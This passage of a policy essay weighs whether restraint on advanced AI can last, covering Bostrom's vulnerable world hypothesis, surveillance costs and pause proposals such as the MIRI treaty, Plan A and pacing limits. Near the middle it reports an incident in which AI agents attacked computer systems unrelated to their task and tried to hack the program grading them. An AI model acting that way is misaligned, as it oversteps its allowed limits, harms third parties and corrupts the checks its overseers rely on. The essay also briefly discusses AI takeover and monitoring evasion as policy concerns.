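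Restraint is also certain to fail eventually if the hazard declines too slowly. For example, if the hazard is 1 per cent in the first year, half a per cent in the second, a third of a per cent in the third and so on, the total grows without limit. But restraint would still have an 87 per cent chance of lasting a million years.

### The reply that temptation never goes away

For their conclusion to hold, people who take this view need the hazard rate never to fall below some positive floor. They have several reasons to expect this. Barnett and colleagues argue that a nation without AI would "quickly fall far behind the rest of the world", so the reward for building it does not shrink the longer a ban lasts. It may even grow, since a lone builder among restrained rivals would gain the greatest advantage. Amodei sees no meaningful enforcement mechanism that could offset that reward. And if Bostrom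 is right that general progress makes neglected technologies easy to develop, each generation would find the ban easier to break than the last. Over several centuries, some governments would also collapse and some customs would die out.

These are good reasons to doubt that the rate will fall quickly and keep falling, but weaker reasons to think it never can, because they assume that today's rivalries and poor enforcement will last into a distant future in which both may have changed. Nobody who holds the view has estimated the floor, either, though how long restraint would last depends heavily on it. If the rate settled at 1 per cent a year, restraint would last about a century on average, and if it settled at one in a million, about a million years. Restraint would be certain to fail eventually in both cases, but whether that would make it pointless is a separate question.

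The argument shows that restraint must eventually fail if the hazard rate never falls below some positive level. The claim that the rate will stay that high is a prediction about politics and human motives, which falling costs alone cannot establish. The prediction is most convincing for the next few decades, when states will still be competing and inspectors will have little experience. The evidence is much weaker for the centuries after that, which a claim about "the end" must also cover.

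## The view that lasting prevention requires surveillance and global governance

Restraint could last if some authority kept pushing the hazard rate down. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) describes the powers such an authority would need. He imagines an invention that makes mass destruction easy, and concludes that only far stronger policing within countries and far stronger global governance would give civilisation general protection against such inventions. He mentions AI as a danger only in passing, but his argument is directly relevant to a world in which almost anyone could afford to build a dangerous system.

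### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which he credits to luck rather than wise policy. Nobody can put a ball back, so if the urn contains a black one and research continues, he expects somebody to draw it eventually.

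Bostrom's main example is an alternative nuclear history. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction that makes atomic bombs possible. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom supposes instead that anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a metal object and some glass.

In this "easy nukes" history, Szilard cannot persuade other physicists to keep quiet without telling them the secret. Even if he convinces President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside government laboratories, some of the students and professors who lose their places will work out why. Scientists abroad will discover the secret independently. The government could try to remove the ingredients instead, but metal is everywhere, and pieces of glass would lie around long after a ban. After a few cities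 had been destroyed, people might accept police raids on homes, paid informers, constant digital monitoring and on-the-spot execution for possessing banned materials. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody is left who can build a bomb.

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) shows how much of the world's safety depends on the scarcity of one ingredient. Electricity with the same energy as a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only about $50,000, and the United States produced one type of thermonuclear bomb for about $8,000 per kilotonne in 2023 dollars. Nuclear weapons are rare because the material they require is hard to make and governments control it.

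Large clusters of AI chips play a similar role today, since few places have them and inspectors know what to look for. If the compute needed for a dangerous system fell far enough, the hardware would be as common as glass. Controlling the hardware would then fail for the same reason as the ban on glass.

### What the hypothesis claims

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make devastation "extremely likely", unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom defines this condition by three features:

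1. States have limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even when over 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes the act.
2. The world has limited capacity for global governance. It has no dependable way to solve coordination problems when countries' vital security interests are at stake.
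3. People and states have diverse motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50 per cent in world GDP that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent is about 1.2 billion people today, and more than double the share of the population killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. He set the threshold below human extinction because even people who distrust surveillance would presumably accept much more of it if nothing else could stop the occasional destruction of whole regions.

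He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks nobody has good grounds for confidence that it is false. Even if it is true, civilisation could survive by leaving the semi-anarchic condition. A vulnerability can also disappear, for instance when somebody invents an affordable defence. But if no defence is possible, the world stays vulnerable for as long as it has the technology, and any protection based on policing must last just as long.

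### Four kinds of vulnerability

Bostrom sorts vulnerabilities by what leads people to do the damage. Of the AI cases below, only the race to superintelligence is his own.

| Type | Source of the danger | Bostrom's example | Possible AI case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people are enough | Easy nukes | A cheap model that helps anyone make a pandemic virus |
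| 2a | Powerful actors have strong incentives to do something devastating | A nuclear first strike that the attacker would survive | Developers racing to launch superintelligence before it is safe |
| 2b | A great many actors each gain by doing slight damage | A much worse version of global warming | Millions of firms handing over decisions to AI until people can no longer take them back |
| 0 | A hidden risk makes disaster the default result, even among well-coordinated actors | A physics experiment that converts the planet into "strange matter" | A system that every expert wrongly believes to be safe |

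Whether a technology creates a Type-1 vulnerability depends on how easy it is to use and how much harm each use does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could instead make a germ that kills billions, Bostrom expects civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years.

A Type-2a vulnerability can lead to catastrophe even if nobody has unusual motives. During the Cold War, each superpower hid missiles on submarines, so neither could expect to strike first and escape retaliation. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, each side would have had reason to attack before the other did. Bostrom's Type-2b example is a climate so sensitive that ordinary emissions would warm the planet by 15 or 20 degrees instead of about 3. No single driver or factory could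 cause the disaster, but everybody would have a reason to contribute to it.

Bostrom illustrates Type-0 with the Castle Bravo bomb test of 1954. Its designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium. Years earlier, physicists had calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, and they were right. If they had found a 1 per cent chance of ignition, the Americans might still have gone ahead, for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first. Bostrom would class that disaster as Type-2a, because rivalry would have caused it, not ignorance. An AI company that knows its system may be uncontrollable but launches it to beat a competitor is in the same position.

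Falling costs can move superintelligence from Type-2a towards Type-1 by bringing it within reach of individuals as well as companies and governments. It does not fit the Type-1 definition exactly, though, because the person who builds it need not be malicious. Bostrom describes a "unilateralist's curse", in which many well-meaning people each judge for themselves whether an act is wise, and somebody probably makes the mistake of going ahead. So the people to worry about would include optimists as well as the apocalyptic residual. The optimists would be far more numerous but easier to deter, since they want to go on living.

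### Why other measures fall short

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe: restricting technology, changing people's motives, preventive policing and global governance. He thinks that stopping technology in general is hopeless, because invention would have to cease almost everywhere, and that permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. But he favours giving up particularly dangerous lines of work, such as using lasers to enrich uranium. A ban on advanced AI would be a restriction of this narrower sort. He doubts that anyone could change people's motives enough, since a single malicious person might be able to cause a catastrophe.

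He also finds gaps in more specific measures. Secrecy fails when somebody rediscovers the secret, and controls on materials fail when the materials are already widely available. The threat of punishment does not stop people who are willing to die. Developing protective technology first can help, but some protections may be much harder to invent than the weapons they are meant to stop.

The remaining options are policing and global governance, and Bostrom argues that some vulnerabilities require both. Police can stop an individual but not a government that wants to build the forbidden technology itself. Stronger domestic control might even make wars worse, since the bloodiest ones have depended on states that could tax and conscript effectively. A global authority could order every state to disarm and send inspectors to check, but someone would still have to watch individuals. If one person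 could kill billions, he writes, it would be unacceptable for any state to refuse to monitor its citizens, even on the grounds of a constitutional right to privacy. For the narrow purpose of preventing devastation, one superpower able to impose its will in an emergency would be enough, without a world parliament.

Some writers on AI policy also see surveillance and global governance as necessary for lasting prevention. Barnett and Scher list as an open research question how little intervention in other countries would be enough to keep the world stable, and they give AI-enabled surveillance as an example. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that it is hard to see how anyone could police global limits on AI without a surveillance system covering all its uses, so a durable global regime may not be possible. The paper recommends relying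 on private governance organisations, which work across borders more easily than governments do.

Bostrom's conclusion is about protection against black balls in general, including ones nobody has thought of. A restraint on one known technology can work with less surveillance while its ingredients remain scarce, because a few chip factories and data centres are much easier to watch than eight billion people. The case for watching everyone depends on how cheap AI becomes, and it is weak as long as dangerous systems need so much hardware that it is hard to hide.

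### The High-tech Panopticon

To show what thorough preventive policing might involve, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon", named after a prison design that lets one guard watch any inmate. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If the software detects something suspicious, it sends the feed to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or dispatch police or a drone. People may take off the tag only where other sensors can monitor them. The software blurs intimate body parts, and both human overseers and AI monitor the officers for abuse. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of the full range of ways such a system could be used.

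He calculates that monitoring the whole world, at about $140 per person per year, would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. With about 7.7 billion people in 2019, the total would have been about $1.1 trillion. That was about 1.2 per cent of world GDP at market exchange rates (roughly $88 trillion), and under 1 per cent only at purchasing-power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries (around $135 trillion). After the growth and inflation since then, $140 a head is about 1 per cent or less of world GDP on either measure.

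The $140 is a supposition, however, not an estimate of what the system would cost. In a March 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel gives a price of 10 cents per million input tokens for a fairly good open-source model that can interpret images. If each tag sent one picture every ten seconds and each picture took up 1,000 tokens, the model would process about 3.2 billion tokens per person per year, at a cost of about $315. That is more than twice Bostrom's figure, and it leaves out the cost of the tags, the network, sound processing and the officers. But the progress that makes forbidden AI cheaper to build also makes surveillance cheaper. If the price of running the model fell to a third, the cost of processing the pictures would fall to $105.

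Labour used to be the main obstacle to mass surveillance. Patel points out that no agency has enough staff to monitor every camera feed and read every message, and that AI removes this limit. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) likewise describes a dramatic fall in the cost and labour of surveillance at scale. In *Machine Surveillance is Being Super-Charged by Large AI Models*, Stanley (2025), an analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, argues that unless the law sets limits, AI could bring about the equivalent of police officers on every block and in every shop, noting everything that passers-by do and wear.

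Surveillance may be harder to make accurate than affordable. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an apocalyptic residual that no threat can deter. One in a million is about 8,200 people worldwide. Software that wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand would flag 8.2 million innocent people, or a thousand for every real plotter. Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people per plotter. To meet even that ratio, software that caught every plotter would need a false-alarm rate of no more than one in ten thousand. Human officers could clear many of the innocent, but only if there were enough officers to review every case.

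He says that success also depends on how long the forbidden act takes, how visible it is and how easily the police can distinguish it from permitted behaviour. Training an AI model usually takes weeks or months, which gives the police time to act. Encryption would not protect the builder, because the tag would record the keyboard and screen. But training a forbidden model looks much like training a permitted one, and software agents could do most of the work without anyone sitting at a keyboard.

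### The argument for acting early

Bostrom argues that if we wait until a black ball comes into view, it may be too late to build the necessary institutions. Governments need time to negotiate, and a single holdout can delay an agreement for decades. During the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that nuclear war was a real threat, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament, and the world spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear arms. A reliable surveillance system would also take many years to build, but a vulnerability might open within days, for example if a blogger worked out how anyone could use a newly published biology result to cause mass destruction.

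He considers building the system in advance and leaving most of it switched off. He admits that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later government could switch it on. As a safeguard he suggests "structured transparency", in which several independent bodies must consent before the system operates and each official sees only the information they need. He adds that a careful project begun in calm times might lower the overall risk of tyranny if it kept a frightened government from starting a cruder one in a crisis.

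Falling AI costs give governments more warning than the blogger does. A $100 million training run would probably take four to seven years to come within an individual's budget, and governments could track the decline as it happened. But an agreement can take decades, and the warning is less useful if nobody recognises that a system is dangerous until long after it first appears. The timing argument is therefore weaker for AI than for an unforeseen discovery in biology, but it still gives governments a reason to start negotiating while only a few companies can build such systems.

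### Whether destruction is getting easier

The economist Robin Hanson responded to an early version of the paper in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 post on the blog Overcoming Bias. He had not yet seen a data series showing that germs, bombs, computer hacking and the like allow ever smaller groups to do ever more damage, as many people in the technology world were warning. He quoted the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who argued in 2012 that one person working alone could kill no more people than someone living 2,000 years ago. He also quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found that nuclear weapons and AK-47 rifles have similar lethality per dollar and that heavier weapons need large support teams. A reader objected in the comments that thieves do not pay to develop what they steal. This applies to AI model weights as well as warheads.

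A missing trend is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because a black ball could arrive suddenly. Nielsen illustrates this with an imaginary planet with magnesium sands and a carbon dioxide atmosphere. Carbon dioxide smothers most fires, so the inhabitants would hardly know what fire was. But magnesium burns hot enough to break down carbon dioxide and release more oxygen. Once somebody learned to make a little oxygen and a strong spark, a single fire might spread across the planet. Nielsen has not checked the chemistry in detail, but the example shows how a long record without disasters can be consistent with extreme vulnerability. He acknowledges the drawback that no ordinary observation could refute the hypothesis, since it concerns every technology that anyone might ever invent.

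AI research has begun to supply some of the data Hanson wanted. Within eight months, models in the UK AI Security Institute's tests went from barely beating a weakly defended network to reliably breaking into a hardened one. In *Which Future?* (2026), Nielsen cites a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt that made an open-weight language model far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic agent by retraining it for a few hundred dollars. Both results concern what models can do in tests, and greater ability need not lead to more actual harm. But they do suggest that expertise, the lack of which has limited small groups in the past, is becoming easier to obtain.

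Nielsen now prefers to treat the world's vulnerability as a matter of degree. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction but could not threaten humanity's survival. By 1960 they plausibly could, using a sizeable share of the world's resources. He thinks that bioengineering has since brought world-changing destruction within plausible reach of smaller actors at a much lower cost. His main worry about superintelligence is that it could find simple "recipes for ruin" many times faster than people do. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that this danger would remain even if the system never escaped human control. For some purposes superintelligence would count as a civilization-destroying technology itself, and for others as a much faster way to discover such technologies.

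### Whether people can steer invention

In the urn model, nobody can know a ball's colour before drawing it. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects that technologies grow out of one another in ways that researchers can study. He proposes a map of these dependencies, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, so that people can identify the black balls and avoid drawing them. People could then monitor the likely sources of danger instead of everything. Nielsen argues similarly in his 2026 essay that there are so many possible technologies that people will never invent most of them, so which ones they do invent depends on their institutions.

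Bostrom concedes part of this. He suggests that the balls might have textures that hint at their colour, and that many people may be reaching into the urn at once for money and fame. The crowd is a problem for Ćirković's proposal because a map that helps cautious researchers avoid a black ball also shows reckless ones where to find it. Somebody must still keep the reckless ones away. The vast number of possible inventions doesn't offer much comfort about AI either. Most individual designs will never exist, but many different designs could lead to the same ability, and companies are already searching for them.

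### Whether the remedy is worse

Bostrom says almost nothing about the drawbacks of surveillance and global governance because, he says, people already know them well. Hanson thinks this makes the analysis lopsided, since anyone who looks for unfamiliar benefits of stronger government should look just as hard for unfamiliar drawbacks. He also worries that extreme cases make bad policy, because for every unlikely disaster that more government might prevent, someone can imagine one it might cause.

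The most serious such case is a state that turns its powers on its own population. Many of the deadliest events in history were massacres and famines that governments inflicted on people within their borders. A world government equipped with the Panopticon could do the same, with no foreign rival to stop it and no other country for its victims to flee to. It might do so even while sincerely trying to protect humanity, because it could do that only by staying in power and so could treat any serious opposition as a threat to human survival. It would also have reasons to suppress harmless inventions that might strengthen its opponents, and to develop dangerous weapons for its own use. Bostrom counts institutional designs and ideologies as technologies, so by his own definition a global surveillance state could be a black ball.

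He anticipates part of this objection in a note. If AI police could crush any revolt and robots could replace workers, he writes, rulers might kill much of their own population, which he classes as a special case of Type-2a. He expects this temptation to weaken in many such scenarios. A ruler with an unbeatable police force would not need mass killing to stay in power, and an automated economy could keep everyone in comfort at little cost. This is weak protection, because people's lives would depend on what the ruler wanted.

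Surveillance might also create some of the people it is supposed to catch. Ćirković names this effect after Ye Wenjie, a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If oppression radicalises people, heavier policing would enlarge the apocalyptic residual, the group of people willing to devastate civilisation. That growth would then seem to justify even heavier policing. The novel is not evidence of how large this effect is, but if one person could devastate civilisation, even a small increase in the group would matter unless the police caught everyone in it.

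In his 2023 notes, Nielsen wonders whether better design could avoid these dangers. His goal is "provably beneficial surveillance", a system with very strong guarantees that it will detect catastrophic acts and leave other freedoms intact. He has not worked out a design. He is surprised by how little harm companies like Apple seem to have done, given that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about the typical citizen. *AI Surveillance and Social Progress*, published on Schneier on Security in 2026, describes a less encouraging precedent from China, which has over 600 million surveillance cameras. A man named Lao Duan had lost his job and failed to repay some loans. When he visited Beijing, the system recognised him at a major intersection and showed his face, name and ID number on a large screen, with a message that he was untrustworthy.

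Bostrom does not recommend building the Panopticon. According to the news site Futurism, he told a TED audience in 2019 that mass surveillance and global governance carry "huge downsides and indeed massive risks". He argues that the hypothesis gives one reason in their favour, roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable, which people must weigh against everything else. The reason also supports only a narrow power to suppress acts that almost everybody abhors, such as destroying a city. Building advanced AI is not currently such an act, because companies, governments and many researchers openly want to do it. To police a lasting ban on advanced AI, a state would need either much wider agreement that building it is intolerable or a broader power than Bostrom's argument supports.

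## The view that restraint is worth having because it buys time

The kind of surveillance system Bostrom describes would have to last as long as the danger it guards against. Many supporters of restraint ask only that a limit hold until something else makes advanced AI safe to build. Axios' *First look* (2026) attributes this view to the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group whose members think people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

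A restraint meant to buy time succeeds if it lasts long enough for the planned work to be finished. Proposed lengths range from a few weeks to several decades, largely because the people proposing them disagree about what that work is and who can do it.

### What the time is for

All of them want time for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), think nobody knows how to align superintelligence. They expect that governments would need years to deal with mass unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power even if somebody quickly found out how to align it. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short, so they would prepare for a long pause that leaders could end early.

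Amodei wants time to study the models that exist now. He argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time could hardly deceive anyone or act on their own. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He also wants the public to have time to decide how society should use AI. In his second essay, Amodei adds that carefully built AI will probably be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly, so he also has protective technology in mind.

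A more unusual suggestion is to make human researchers more intelligent. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) lists human intelligence amplification beside alignment as something to work on during a global pause, which he hopes would last decades. Amplification might take that long, because if the method worked on embryos, they would have to grow up before they could do research.

The main disagreement is over whether alignment research needs more capable AI. If it does, a halt at today's level would deprive researchers of their best tools. Scher and colleagues concede that AI systems might solve alignment if companies proceeded far more cautiously than they do now, but call relying on this an irresponsible gamble. Early systems may be too weak to solve it, and stronger ones would pose the danger the research is meant to remove.

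### A halt that could last decades

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require official approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need no permission. The upper threshold is low by current standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so nobody could legally repeat its training, though people could go on using existing models. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous.

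The United States and China would lead the coalition. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the pause elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. They therefore want to include every country and use sanctions, or stronger measures if necessary, against any that refuse. Members would locate existing chips, gather them in monitored facilities and track new ones from the factory.

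These controls could not hold for decades if methods kept improving. Suppose a dangerous system requires 10²⁶ FLOP with today's methods. If methods improved threefold each year, developers could build it with less than 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over four years, and if they improved sixfold, in about two and a half. The requirement would stay above 10²⁴ FLOP for thirty years only if methods improved by no more than about 17 per cent a year. This is why the treaty bans research that advances general AI.

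Under the proposal, developers of permitted medium-sized models could use only approved methods, and inspectors would treat any new method they found as evidence of forbidden research. Sudden advances are a concern as well as steady ones. The proposal cites an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the compute required by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Another such invention could make the thresholds ineffective with little warning.

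The treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift it once alignment researchers have a years-long record of solving the problems they take on and experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to build superintelligence. They admit that the treaty may fail before then. Leaders might have to choose between the risk that a secret project builds superintelligence and the risk of abandoning the treaty to build it themselves.

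### Plan A and its deadline

*AI 2040*, from the AI Futures Project, describes a shorter delay, called Plan A. It presents the plan as a detailed scenario that is mainly a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) say in their announcement of the plan that superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

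Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains how the plan would work:

1. Both countries move nearly all their AI chips to data centres that the other side can audit.
2. Companies go on training more capable systems in the early 2030s, under a ceiling that both governments raise at the same rate.
3. The governments stop raising the ceiling in the mid-2030s, when AI reaches the level of the most brilliant humans. These systems work on alignment inside guarded data centres, whose network connections are so slow that copying out a model would take decades.
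4. Once people are very sure that the systems are aligned, perhaps around 2040, governments give them the final say over dangerous powers such as launching nuclear weapons. Humans continue to decide ordinary policy.

Alexander gives several reasons for finishing within a decade or two. The most important is that the deal may collapse, as arms control treaties have. The next is that a country may cheat. The plan estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a country secretly using the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. He also points out that a long delay would leave the world exposed to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that aligned AI might prevent.

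Alexander's remaining reason is falling costs. Once ordinary academic hardware is enough to train a dangerous system, neither country can be sure the other isn't hiding a few supercomputers. Governments could slow this trend with little sacrifice, but he thinks stopping it might require measures that seem authoritarian or a general economic slowdown. Plan A therefore treats algorithmic progress as setting a deadline.

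The proposal would even make all AI research public, so that governments can see what developers are doing and dozens of companies can catch up with the leaders. Scher and colleagues, by contrast, would ban much of that research. Publishing everything makes it harder for one company or country to gain a secret lead, but it also gives everyone the methods that make AI cheaper. If the deal then collapsed, the race would resume with many more competitors near the front.

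The authors do not assume that the deal would hold. According to Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, they estimate a chance of roughly 48 per cent that it would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. If that risk were spread evenly over time, the hazard rate would be about 6.5 per cent a year, and the chance of finishing the work before the deal failed would depend heavily on how long the work took:

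| Years the work takes | Chance that the deal is still working |
|---|---|
| 5 | 72% |
| 10 | 52% |
| 20 | 27% |
| 30 | 14% |

A stricter treaty might be more or less durable, so these figures do not carry over directly to the MIRI proposal. But anyone who wants thirty years has to explain why their agreement would be much more durable than this one. Friedman objects that a scenario cannot test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy depends on. Individual authors put the chance of Plan A happening at only 3 to 15 per cent. Those estimates are a good reason to doubt that governments will sign such a deal, but they do not weaken the case for a deadline if governments do sign.

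### A year from moving compute

Larsen and Dean, who co-wrote Plan A, have since proposed a measure that companies could start sooner. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) asks each company to log every job that runs on its chips, classify the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would check. Companies would then shift compute away from capabilities research, meaning any work that makes AI more capable, and towards safety research and serving customers.

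Larsen and Dean estimate that capping capabilities research at 15 per cent of a company's compute from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, by roughly a year. The cap would cover experiments as well as final training runs, so it would also slow the discovery of better methods, but not stop it. A percentage cap also allows more compute for research as companies buy more chips. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, a company devotes 64 per cent of its compute to capabilities research. Once it had 4.3 times as much compute, 15 per cent would equal the amount it originally used for that research.

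Larsen and Dean think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use the year to replace the cap with a stronger, more durable arrangement, either Plan A or an international agreement of the kind MIRI favours. They published the proposal quickly and say they are not very confident in any of its details.

### Amodei's pacing proposal

Amodei rejects a halt but hopes a slowdown will gain an extra year or two. Two developments in 2026 persuaded him that companies should slow down. The first was that AI systems had begun to speed up AI research, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take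 over the entire internet.

He proposed three steps in September. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. In November he suggested laws that would include a limit on how fast AI systems can improve AI.

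Anthropic adopted a small version of the speed limit. It will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*, a newsletter post on the essay, that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic is also delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days absurdly short. He had compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he thinks the driver should stop. After the first essay he thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50, but he revised the figure to 85 after the second.

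Häggström supposes, optimistically, that Anthropic would need six more generations of models once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks. Under the proposed law, the six waits would total 12 to 18 months, close to the year or two that Amodei wants. The real delay would be shorter, because the speed limit slows only the newest source of algorithmic progress, and human researchers and older models could keep working during each wait. Each wait also ends on a fixed day, whether or not anyone has learned enough to make the next step safe.

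How much a year or two is worth depends on how hard alignment is. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that Amodei has to assume that competent work and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he thinks even Anthropic's best practice is "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. If he is right, an extra year helps only when people use it to arrange a longer delay.

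Alexander describes an even shorter kind of restraint for a world where governments fail to agree on a pause. The leading safety-minded companies would stop together for as long as they stayed ahead of the nearest company that refused, which might be two months or six. They would use the time to do alignment research with their most advanced systems, then release a superintelligence just before the rival caught up. Alexander considers the plan dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better one in that situation.

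### Limits based on pretraining loss

The proposals so far restrict chips, research or time. The common limits that OpenAI's Pachocki proposed in November 2026 would instead apply to a model's pretraining loss, along with other measurements, until developers reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. He expresses loss as perplexity:

perplexity = e^L

where L is the average loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better.

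Unlike a compute threshold, a limit based on a model's loss accounts for better methods, because they lower loss just as more chips do. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes someone at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, who prefers perplexity to compute alone for this reason.

Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures, which indicate how soon a limit might start to matter. Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the earlier rate, OpenAI would have taken four and a half years to reach a limit 0.1 below its current loss, but at the later rate it would take less than eight months.

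Kaplan welcomed the idea but raised several objections. His first was that pretraining loss does not capture the effect of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing well. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

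He also thinks developers could game the measure with almost no effort by changing how they train a model to make its loss look worse without changing its abilities. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it would assign zero probability to some of the text it had to predict, yet it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would easily catch that trick, but would find it harder to judge a company that had a plausible reason for changing how it divides text into tokens.

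Kaplan also worries that limiting only pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports from Anthropic's response that companies could also use the delay to find better ways to train models. A limit on loss stops developers from finishing a better model but doesn't stop the cost of one from falling. Larsen and colleagues would also limit pretraining research, because others could steal the unused methods.

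They still think a limit on loss would be better than none, because companies could correct and extend a shared standard once they had one. Kaplan wants to keep loss but add measures of a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. The objection about reinforcement learning is the most serious, and Pachocki had already acknowledged that his measure misses advances outside pretraining. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through later training alone. If so, a limit on loss by itself would buy very little time.

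### How a temporary restraint ends

Critics can object that temporary restraint without a clear exit condition will either lapse or become permanent. It lapses if governments lose interest or a rival pulls ahead before the work is done, and it becomes permanent if nobody can prove that the work is finished. Pachocki's milestone could lead to either outcome, since companies eager to proceed could set it low and opponents could keep raising it. The MIRI conditions are more detailed, but they require experts to agree about how a system more intelligent than any of them would behave.

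Scher and colleagues can reply that nobody can choose a sensible end date in advance, because nobody knows how hard alignment is. A fixed date would end the halt even if researchers had made no progress. Plan A partly avoids the problem by raising its ceiling in stages. Governments can learn from each stage before allowing the next, and people receive some of AI's benefits along the way, which may keep them willing to wait. But somebody must still decide when the systems are trustworthy enough to take control of nuclear weapons, and a mistake then could be irreversible.

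As AI costs fall, restraint is more likely to lapse than to become permanent by accident. If governments neglect a compute threshold, it soon stops restraining anything important. A ban on research could last longer through inertia, but officials would still have to keep finding and stopping people who broke it. A lapse would not necessarily waste the whole effort, because what researchers had learned about alignment would still be useful. However, any cheaper training methods they had discovered in the meantime would also remain available.

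Some people would not mind if the restraint became permanent. Alexander lists several possible uses of a global pause, including taking steps to "fortify" it so that it can last indefinitely. Anyone who chooses that course can no longer answer the argument from falling costs by saying that they only need a few decades.

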